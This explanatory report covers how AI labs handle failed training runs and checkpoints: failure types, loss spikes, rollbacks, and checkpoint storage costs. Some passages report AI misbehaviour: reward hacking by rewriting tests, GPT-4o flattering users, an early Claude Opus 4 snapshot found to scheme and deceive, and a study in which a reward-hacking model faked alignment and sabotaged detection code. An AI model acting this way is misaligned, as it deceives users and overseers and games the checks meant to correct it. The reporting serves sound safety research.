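# What AI labs do with failed training runs and checkpoints

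## Checkpoints, and the ways a training run can fail

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model at one moment in its training. Labs, the companies and institutes that train large models, save many checkpoints during a training run, which is one continuous attempt to train a model with a given design, data and settings. Most checkpoints never become a product. Some come from runs that crashed or scored too low, some hold models that cheated or broke rules, and others come from projects the lab dropped for a better idea. Many still work, so the lab has to decide which to keep, who may load them, and whether to test them further or build on them.

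### From raw text to a finished model

A language model consists of a fixed design and billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Labs track progress through the loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall during training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

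A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists three post-training steps for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference optimization, which shifts it towards the answers that judges prefer; and reinforcement learning.

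In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs use it to teach a model to write code, solve science problems, be honest and avoid harm.

Many projects add a shorter stage, called midtraining, between the two. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, trained its small model SmolLM3 on another 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining so that it could handle longer texts, according to the company's *SmolLM3*.

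### What a checkpoint holds

Anyone who has a model's weights and its design can run the model, test it or train it further. Someone who copies the weights of an abandoned model has a working model.

Resuming a training run exactly takes more than the weights. A lab also needs the records kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the run's position in the training data. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size and direction of the next adjustment. The weights and the optimizer's records together make up the training state. Without the optimizer's records, a lab can still continue from the weights, but training will follow a somewhat different path than the original run would have.

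Labs save the full state because hardware breaks. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, according to *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. After a failure, engineers load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. Some copies are kept only for this kind of recovery. Google DeepMind, for example, has described recovering its Gemini training from copies in the memory of other chips in the cluster, without reading from disk.

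A crash therefore seldom ends a run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a job and a training run on Meta's clusters. The scheduler limits each job to seven days, and a single failed task can force it to reallocate the whole job, so a pretraining run of several weeks may consist of many jobs. Because the checkpoints have to outlast each job, Meta stores them separately from it.

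### The tree of a real project

A project's checkpoints form a tree that starts before the main run, with small trial runs that compare data and settings. Researchers call a trial an ablation when it removes or changes one element to see the effect. Small trials can mislead. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of how the company trained SmolLM3, includes cases in which promising results did not carry over to the larger model. Labs also run bigger rehearsals, often called derisking runs, before they commit to the full run.

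If the loss starts to climb during the main run, or an evaluation reveals a problem, engineers can do a rollback, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there with a different setting. The checkpoints that the first attempt produced after that point are not used to continue the run, though they may remain in storage.

Labs also branch training runs on purpose. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute tried several data orderings in midtraining, which it called ingredients. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a study that used the project's public checkpoints, reports that the third ingredient became the final checkpoint for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters (weights), while the institute merged several ingredients for the 7-billion and 13-billion models by averaging their weights. The one-billion-parameter models trained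 on the other orderings are abandoned continuations. They are complete models that share the released model's pretraining and differ from it only in the last stretch of training.

Post-training adds more branches, since each new attempt can start from a copy of the same base model. Some branches are released as separate models, such as the instruction-following and reasoning variants of Olmo 3.

### Four kinds of failure

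A failed checkpoint here means one that the lab has decided not to develop or release, for whatever reason. The reasons fall into four groups.

A technical failure is a fault in the hardware, the software or the arithmetic of training. The run crashes and cannot recover, or it diverges, meaning the loss keeps rising until the model's output is useless. Hugging Face lost a large amount of work when a technical fault led it to restart a SmolLM3 training run after one trillion tokens.

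In a capability failure, the run finishes properly, but the model scores too low for what it cost. The unused OLMo 2 orderings are a low-cost example. GPT-4.5 shows how a very expensive run could be judged the same way, although OpenAI did release it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. The model scored 137 on Anthropic's in-house capability index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, which had a worse pretraining loss but much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. Both scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

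In a behaviour failure, the model misuses its abilities by cheating, flattering its users or breaking rules. One common cause is reward hacking, where the model earns a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. If a coding exercise checks only that the tests pass, a model can get full marks by rewriting the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (a task plus its scoring rule). According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that if a flaw in just one of them rewards misbehaviour, intensive training can amplify it. The best-known case of a lab withdrawing a model because of its behaviour is Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI locked away in July 2026.

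Strategy failures happen to healthy runs. The lab finds a cheaper method or shifts its chips to another project, and no longer needs the model it is training. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less than GPT-4.5. A change like that can leave a lab with no use for a run it began under the old plan. Safety work can also change a schedule. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights.

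Only a capability failure is a finding about a model's ability. A crash results from a fault in machines or code, and a change of plan reflects the alternatives. Misbehaviour is harder to interpret, because exploiting a loophole can take skill. Anthropic ran automated audits on four Claude models that had gone through the same post-training, and the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence that stronger models behave better, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Four models from one company are also too few to justify inferring a model's strength from its conduct.

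So a failed or unreleased model can still be strong. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. They scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4. The charts label the three only as internal models and don't indicate that Anthropic has abandoned them, but they show that a stored model can be well ahead of anything on sale.

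A low score may reflect the stage of training more than the limits of the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 models, gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage. The model's combined mathematics score was 23.5 after pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than two per cent more, and the score rose to 59.8. It then fell to 54.4 after the stage that extended the model to longer texts.

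### How much of the computing goes on experiments

Labs spend a small part of their research computing budgets on the final training runs of released models. In the most detailed estimate for a leading company, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 at $5 billion, including about $500 million for those runs.

The $5 billion total combines $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training compute with Epoch AI's estimate of $2 billion for research compute. OpenAI booked $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. A longer spread would raise the total and shrink the share of the final runs. The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, and include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the final runs covers GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3,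 the video model Sora Turbo and some smaller releases.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed how much they spent on research computing when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
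| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends on a rough guess about its Hailuo video models, and without them the share drops to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu also note that they measured spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

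The other 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending was not all spent on failures. It covers scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research as well as models the company never released, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much went to each.

More precise figures exist for Olmo 3, an open project. Morrison and colleagues found that development, in which they include experiments, failed runs and ablations, took 82.2 per cent of all the compute behind it. They compare this with about 50 per cent in earlier work. However, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) gives that 50 per cent as a proportion of the impact of training, which would make development about a third of the total for development and training. If the studies are otherwise comparable, development's share rose more than the newer study suggests. The Olmo 3 models are small by commercial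 standards, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the ratio may not hold for a company like OpenAI.

More recent company figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The R&D total includes final training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

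### Where public evidence comes from

Outsiders learn about failed checkpoints from six main kinds of source.

- Open training logs and checkpoints, such as those of Hugging Face and the Allen Institute, show dead ends in the most detail. Even here the labels can be unreliable: *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the main published file of the smallest OLMo 2 model did not match the final checkpoint of the ingredient it supposedly came from.
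- Technical reports describe the stages of a model that succeeded, and mention failures when they explain a design choice.
- Incident reports appear after something has gone wrong, and cover the models involved in it.
- Company policies and safety frameworks record what a lab has promised to do, which may differ from its practice.
- Journalism supplies much of what is known about internal decisions and budgets. Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate rests on reporting by The Information and The New York Times.
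- Experiments, mostly on small or open models, test what an old checkpoint could do or what would happen if someone reused it.

Some outside evaluators now see more than any of these sources contain, though they cannot always share it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

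## Deciding that a run has failed

When a training run goes wrong, a lab can fix the fault and continue from the current weights (patching forward), roll back to an earlier checkpoint, restart from the beginning, or abandon the run. Patching forward keeps the most completed training, but also any damage already in the weights.

### Warning signs

The most familiar sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden jump in prediction error. Many spikes are harmless. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) sorts them by whether the loss recovers quickly, recovers slowly, or never fully recovers. It includes examples from the preparations for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model released in 2022. A 13-billion-parameter trial had many spikes, some of them huge, and recovered quickly from all of them. But a run can still diverge after it starts to recover from a spike, as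 one attempt at 104 billion parameters did.

Marin, an open project led from Stanford, faced this uncertainty with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The loss spiked far more often than it had in the project's 8-billion-parameter run. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team carried on, partly because the model was doing much better than the team's smaller test models had with the same amount of computation. Around step 80,000, the run had what Marin called the "Bad Spike", which was small in absolute terms, but the loss then settled at a higher level than before.

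Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which measures how large a change the latest batch of data calls for. In the Marin run, it was usually about 0.2, and much higher values often came just before a spike. The size of the change the optimizer actually made jumped even earlier, according to Marin's retrospective.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports two further signals from the training of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B. When the loss diverged, the numbers in the model's final layer tended to surge and the loss scale to crash to zero. The loss scale is a multiplier that keeps very small gradients from vanishing in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Software lowers it whenever a calculation overflows, so a crash means the overflows keep happening.

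Sometimes the loss looks healthy and only benchmark scores reveal a fault. Hugging Face's three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 was performing below expectations after one trillion tokens of training because of a bug in how the software split the model across chips.

In reinforcement learning, a rising reward can be a bad sign because it may come from reward hacking. A separate test that stays fixed throughout training is more reliable. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to supervise reinforcement-learning runs. In one experiment they deliberately began with a crude grader and no limit on how far the model could drift. Training looked normal at first, but without intervention, accuracy on the fixed test fell from about 65 per cent to 56 per cent by step 64. Their monitoring agents raise an alarm over invalid numbers or a long streak without a new best score,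 and also read sample answers for signs that the grader is wrong.

### Finding the cause

Hardware failure is the simplest cause to rule out. During OPT-175B's two months of training, Meta's engineers paused the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. Each time they ran diagnostics, removed the suspect machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also resumed automatically more than 70 times. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes based partly on Meta's published logbook, the job was running for between 51.7 and 58.9 per cent of the time. Marin also lost machines early in its run, when it used spare capacity that Google could reclaim, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery as nearly automatic.

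If the trouble comes back on healthy machines, engineers next suspect the data. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had loss spikes at irregular intervals. When the PaLM team trained a different checkpoint on the batches from around a spike, no spike appeared. The spikes therefore came from particular batches combined with a particular state of the model, not from data that were bad in themselves.

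Marin found two data faults in Bison, the final stage of its 32-billion-parameter run. One appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text stayed steady. An unstable model would normally have done worse on both. The team concluded that its low-compute shuffling method was feeding the model many similar documents in a row.

The second fault appeared on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where Bison scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. It scored much higher when the prompts were formatted differently. GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data in a different layout from the standard test, and the model then handled the standard layout badly. The leak therefore lowered the score, although leaks usually inflate scores.

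Teams also diagnose a fault by trying repairs and seeing which ones work. After the Bad Spike, Marin rebuilt the optimizer's records from the last good checkpoint. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Training with Muon, a different optimizer, looked promising but then diverged too. The team inferred that the fault was in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the text. It discarded these trial runs. In its retrospective, the team estimated them at about 20 billion tokens, but the 2,000 steps it lists would come to about 67 billion at the run's batch size.

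### Patching forward

Patching makes the most sense when a run has already used a lot of computing and the fault has a known fix. By step 80,000, Marin's model had processed 2.68 trillion tokens. The team kept the weights, added a component called QK-Norm, which limits the size of certain numbers inside the attention layers, and continued training. The spikes disappeared. The loss jumped after the change, then caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens according to the log written at the time, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective. Either figure is less than half a per cent of the tokens of training that a restart would have discarded.

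Temporary fixes can also delay a lasting one. The Marin team had tightened its limit on gradients at step 56,400, limited the size of updates from step 72,200, and skipped steps that looked like outliers. These measures reduced the spikes but didn't stop them. The team already knew that other labs used QK-Norm, but its 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it. The retrospective attributes the delay to "hubris".

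Tang and colleagues' experiments also give qualified support for patching. They compared AutoRL with a general-purpose coding agent supervising the same kind of run, and gave each 273 training steps. The coding agent rolled back four times and spent 122 of its steps repeating parts of the run it had already covered. AutoRL made 20 changes and withdrew four, but never returned to an earlier checkpoint. Its model reached a peak accuracy of 41.58 per cent, against 32.11 per cent for the coding agent's. But AutoRL also had more agents, with specialised roles and tools, and it examined a wider range of possible faults, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the coding agent lost by rolling back.

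### Rolling back

A rollback suits a fault that began at a known point. Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024) recounts that the PaLM team never found the root cause of its loss spikes but got past them by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. According to the PaLM paper, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which loses very little of a long run.

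Choosing the checkpoint is harder when damage builds up before anyone sees it, because the newest checkpoint before the visible divergence could already be too late. For OPT-175B, Meta's team looked for a point where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the numbers in the final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. The team then lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and resumed training from there.

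Waiting for a run to recover is a risky alternative to rolling back. *Lessons learned*, a set of notes by BigScience, the research collaboration that trained BLOOM, describes an attempt to train the 104-billion-parameter model in which the loss spiked at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. According to the notes, runs more often did not recover, and changing the random seed usually just moved the problem elsewhere.

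A rollback undoes the damage but may not remove its cause. LLM360, a group that trains open models, had a spike while training its K2 model that began after checkpoint 160 and lasted for about 34 checkpoints. It returned to checkpoint 160, and training was normal until a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted for about eight checkpoints. LLM360 published the spiked checkpoints alongside the corresponding normal ones so that others could study the difference, according to its model card *K2 Spike 2*.

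After a crash, a rollback may be the only way to continue. One AutoRL run, which trained a coding model for 14.7 days, failed 11 times. Seven failures involved invalid numbers, three came from faults in the machines or their communication, and one came from an earlier repair that had mixed two incompatible number formats. AutoRL's agents resumed from a saved checkpoint each time, and the model's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.29 to 63.20 per cent.

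### Restarting or abandoning

A full restart makes sense when every earlier checkpoint has the fault. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip should have had its own random seed, but all used the same one. The mistake was present from the start of the run, so a rollback would not have removed it. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) identifies the shared seed as the reason for the full restart. Hugging Face found the mistake one trillion tokens into a run planned for about 11 trillion, when starting again was still affordable.

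Some design changes also seem to require a restart. The BigScience notes say that the extra normalisation layer they recommend has its own weights and can only be added at the start of training. Marin later added a different kind of normalisation to a half-trained model without trouble, so teams may be able to change a model mid-run more often than the notes suggest.

BigScience gave up on its 104-billion-parameter model after several months in which each new attempt made a little progress and then diverged. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the effort "a complete failure" and attributes it to FP16, which cannot hold numbers much above 65,500, so even 256 times 256 is too large. Bekman and Foreman also blame the data, which contained a lot of garbage. For the final BLOOM model, the team switched to a number format with a wider range, cleaned the data and added a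 normalisation layer. That run had a single spike and recovered within 200 steps. Because the team made all three changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Marin's decision to drop Bison was less obvious. The stage had run for 32,000 steps and 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of all the tokens the project processed for this model. The team went back to step 160,000, repeated the stage with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data, and called the new version Mantis.

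| Model | Average of 19 benchmarks | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bison, abandoned | 63.0 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| Mantis, released | 65.2 | 69.1 | 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B, released by the Allen Institute | 63.2 | 76.4 | 23.8 |

Marin's abandoned model, Bison, was on average about as good as one that another lab had released. Marin's model card still lists Bison's scores but leaves its tokens out of the official training total of 6.4 trillion.

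### When the failure is in behaviour

A model can misbehave even when every technical signal looks good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

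The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked fine, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released it anyway. On 27 April it patched the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say what it did with the withdrawn model's weights. It said that in future it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

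Anthropic caught a failure before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. It attributed the results largely to a fault it already knew about, which was that the snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. The company had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent this.

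Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Based on its own tests, which were similar but not identical to Apollo's, it judged that it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice applied to one checkpoint, and Anthropic treated it as a reason to keep training rather than to drop the model. Repeating Apollo's tests on the released version would have given stronger evidence that the fix worked.

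*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examines whether further training really removes bad behaviour. The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit.

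At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every test of misalignment, including tests unrelated to coding. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it faking good behaviour about half the time. When they asked it to write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools over many steps. Three other methods worked better: making the safety training more varied, preventing the cheating in the first place, and changing the instructions during reinforcement learning to describe cheating as acceptable in that setting. With the changed instructions, the model still cheated more than 99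 per cent of the time, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

These results are evidence against the most convenient fix, which is to keep the model and add the usual safety training. That can produce a model that passes chat tests but misbehaves elsewhere, which is harder to manage than one that fails openly. Going back to a checkpoint from before the cheating began avoids this problem if the lab also fixes the training environments. Otherwise, the model will probably learn the same tricks again. The lab also needs to know when the cheating began and to have kept a checkpoint from before then. For its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept a permanent checkpoint only every 20,000 steps and deleted the more frequent temporary ones during the run.

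The study did not compare a rollback with a patch directly, and its model had received an unusually thorough introduction to cheating. Varied safety training also succeeded, which shows that a patch can work. Even so, the findings suggest that AutoRL's repairs may have been incomplete. Its agents fixed a faulty grader while training continued, and accuracy rose to 73 per cent, but the weights still carried whatever the model had learned from that grader. Tang and colleagues tested the model on mathematics, general knowledge and coding, but not for misalignment.

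### What a failure record should contain

A useful record of a failed run starts with the parent checkpoint, the exact saved copy of the model from which the run began. AutoRL records this for every resumed run. If its agents return to step 100, the new run inherits the history up to that step, and the observations from the abandoned continuation stay available as research notes. Without that separation, someone reading the logs could think the current model had received the abandoned training. Tang and colleagues describe keeping the observations, which requires much less than keeping the abandoned weights.

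The record also needs to include the data and settings that the run actually used. Marin had corrected its software to exclude the GSM8K test file, but Bison trained on an older copy of the dataset that was still stored on the cluster. The team had also switched off one of its safeguards by mistake between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000, just before the Bad Spike. Neither error would have appeared in a record of what the team intended. To avoid this problem, AutoRL confirms that each change has taken effect and notes the step at which it did.

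Detailed data records can also help explain why a model behaves badly after training. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) reports that one stage of Olmo 3's post-training improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced part of the change to individual training examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had published the examples and the intermediate checkpoints.

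The reason for stopping should be specific enough for someone else to check. The public record of Marin's run gives the step, the failed remedies and the evidence that pointed to the attention layers, so a later engineer can learn much more from it than from the word "unstable". Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to a discussion thread, the training logs and a one-line conclusion.

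Finally, the record should name who made the decision and who disagreed. AutoRL stores dissenting views alongside each recommendation, and a separate agent makes the final decision. In the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed something that the metrics didn't show, and OpenAI's managers had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers. If a lab records only the numbers, a later team that finds the checkpoint in storage will see that it passed its tests but won't know that anyone had concerns.

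## What is kept, what is deleted and what each costs

A large training run saves its state as a checkpoint hundreds or thousands of times. Training software can delete older checkpoints automatically, sometimes before anyone knows that the run has failed. Which checkpoints remain therefore depends partly on settings that engineers chose to save time and disk space.

### How often a run saves

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes work when a machine fails. The Young/Daly rule gives the interval with the smallest total loss. Let T be the time between saves, δ the time a save takes, and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures cost a fraction T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives:

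T = √(2δM)

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this rule to the 504-GPU cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. Training ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, so M was about 56.2 hours, or 202,000 seconds. In the main stage of pretraining, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds. The best interval between saves was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,000), which is about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

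The team saved a checkpoint every 133.5 minutes. Saving and lost work together took up 2.2 per cent of the training time, compared with about 1.3 per cent at the best interval. Over a 90-day run, the difference would be about 19 hours.

The rule assumes that failures happen at random, which was only partly true here. Operators stopped some runs just after a save and lost three to six minutes, while an unexpected failure could lose them two to three hours. Loading the checkpoint and the data also took about 33 minutes at each restart, and more frequent saves would not have shortened that.

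The Young/Daly rule also leaves out disk space. A 90-day run that saved every 45 minutes would produce 2,880 checkpoints. At about 1.3 terabytes (TB) each, they would fill about 3,700 TB, more than the cluster's capacity of about 2,250 TB. The team actually saved less often. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, which would take up about 680 TB if all were kept. Storage use grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mostly because of checkpoints, so the team had probably deleted some files.

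Larger clusters fail more often, so they need more frequent saves. Epoch AI applied the same formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that each save took 2.5 seconds, and got an interval of about four minutes. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses a simpler rule of about 20 saves between expected failures. In *Take a Break*, a talk for the memory maker Micron, Mazzie (2026) instead works back from a target of spending 97.5 per cent of the time on useful training.

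| Cluster | Basis | Time between saves | Saves in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs | Actual practice, Lablup | 133.5 minutes | about 970 |
| 504 GPUs | Young/Daly rule | 45 minutes | about 2,900 |
| 16,000 chips | MLCommons | 9.3 minutes | about 14,000 |
| 16,384 GPUs | Epoch AI | 4 minutes | about 32,000 |
| 100,000 chips | MLCommons | 1.5 minutes | about 87,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs | Mazzie | 30 to 40 seconds | 180,000 to 225,000 |

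Only the first row records what a team did. The other rows are calculations. The two estimates for 100,000 chips differ by more than a factor of two because they are based on different targets.

Most of these saves never need to reach long-term storage. Mazzie describes a tiered system in which each machine first saves to its own memory or solid-state drive, and some checkpoints are then copied to shared storage. Saving locally is fast, but the copies can be lost if the machine fails. In *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training*, VAST Data, which sells shared storage, describes a training run for a model with 800 billion parameters. A new checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes, and copying it took a median of 3.6 minutes.

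According to *smol training HF* (2025), a reader's notes on Hugging Face's training playbook, the company's team saved checkpoints to local disks every two hours and uploaded them to Amazon's cloud storage so that the disks would not fill up.

### How large a checkpoint is

The final weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB, at two bytes per parameter. A full training state is much larger because it also includes the optimizer's records. A 2024 presentation hosted by VI4IO, a data storage research community, puts the training state in memory at about seven times the size of the weights, or 14 TB for this model.

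MLCommons publishes checkpoint sizes for a benchmark that measures how quickly storage systems can save and load them. Its figures support the estimate.

| Parameters | Full checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 105 GB | 13.1 |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 13.0 |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 13.1 |
| 1 trillion | 15 TB | 15.0 |

Of the 15 TB for the largest model, 13.2 TB is optimizer state and 1.8 TB is weights. Solar Open's actual checkpoints are also consistent with this, at about 12.7 bytes per parameter.

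The largest size, 14 TB, is less certain than the others because MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives 18 TB for the same trillion-parameter model. A 2026 talk from OpenSFS, a group that supports open-source file systems, also gives 18 TB. It lists the model's dimensions, which imply nearly 1.2 trillion parameters, or about 15 bytes per parameter at 18 TB. Using the 18 TB figure would raise the storage costs below by 29 per cent.

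Deleting the optimizer state shrinks a checkpoint by more than 85 per cent, but the lab can then no longer resume the original run exactly. That may not matter much for a rejected model, but it is a serious problem for a team that wants to replay the training steps just before a failure.

Compressing a checkpoint is a compromise between keeping it in full and deleting it. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the saved weights 16-fold and the optimizer's records twofold. At those ratios, a 14 TB checkpoint would still take up about 6 TB, because the optimizer's records make up most of the file.

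A model's layers change at different speeds during post-training, so *LayerCheck* (2026) saves more space by storing a layer only when it has changed significantly since its last save. The method cut the total size of a run's checkpoints by up to 22.6 times compared with other advanced systems. After a restart, the loss differed by at most 0.54 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run, and benchmark scores matched.

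Those tests show that the method is good enough for recovery, but an investigation requires a more exact copy of the model. A *LayerCheck* file can combine layers saved at different moments, so the restored model may never have existed in exactly that form during training. A small difference that would not matter after a crash could mislead someone trying to find the step at which a model began to cheat.

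### A storage bill for a trillion-parameter model

In the cheapest US regions, Google Cloud's 2026 list price for standard storage is about $0.020 per gibibyte (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte) per month, according to *Cloud Storage pricing*. Archive storage, meant for rarely read data, costs about $0.0012. The table applies these prices to one checkpoint and to 200.

| What the lab keeps | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
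|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one copy | 2 TB | $447 | $27 |
| Full training state, one copy | 14 TB | $3,130 | $188 |
| Weights, 200 checkpoints | 400 TB | $89,400 | $5,400 |
| Full training state, 200 checkpoints | 2,800 TB | $626,000 | $37,600 |

Keeping the final weights of a failed model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Ten years of standard storage would cost less than $4,500 at these prices. Even 200 full training states would cost $626,000 a year to store, or about 0.001 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026.

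If a lab kept every checkpoint from a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, saving on the schedule MLCommons calculates for that many chips, it would have about 87,000 of them. At 14 TB each, they would fill 1.2 million TB and cost roughly $270 million a year in standard storage. Nearly all of them would be almost identical to the checkpoints saved just before and after.

Real bills will differ because a lab may own its storage or negotiate a discount, and it will probably want a second copy in another place. Archive storage is also a poor place for short-lived files. Google Cloud, for example, charges for at least 365 days even if the customer deletes the data sooner. Reading archived data costs $0.05 per GiB, so retrieving a 14 TB checkpoint would cost about $650, more than storing it for three years.

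Smaller organisations run short of storage sooner. A team with a fixed amount of disk space can keep saving checkpoints only until the next one no longer fits. In *Beyond Throughput Benchmarking Storage*, a talk from the US government's Argonne laboratory, Zheng (2025) estimates that 1,000 checkpoints need 1,000 TB of storage. Solar Open's storage went from 20 to 43 per cent full in 55 days.

At the other extreme, some fine-tuning produces very small checkpoints. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the lab only has to save those. OpenPipe's *Deleting Checkpoints*, a guide to software for training AI agents, gives their size as 80 to 150 megabytes per checkpoint. The checkpoints from its example run of 50 steps take up about 6 gigabytes, and automatic deletion reduces that to 240 megabytes. At the standard price above,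 this saves about 11 cents a month.

### What automatic pruning removes

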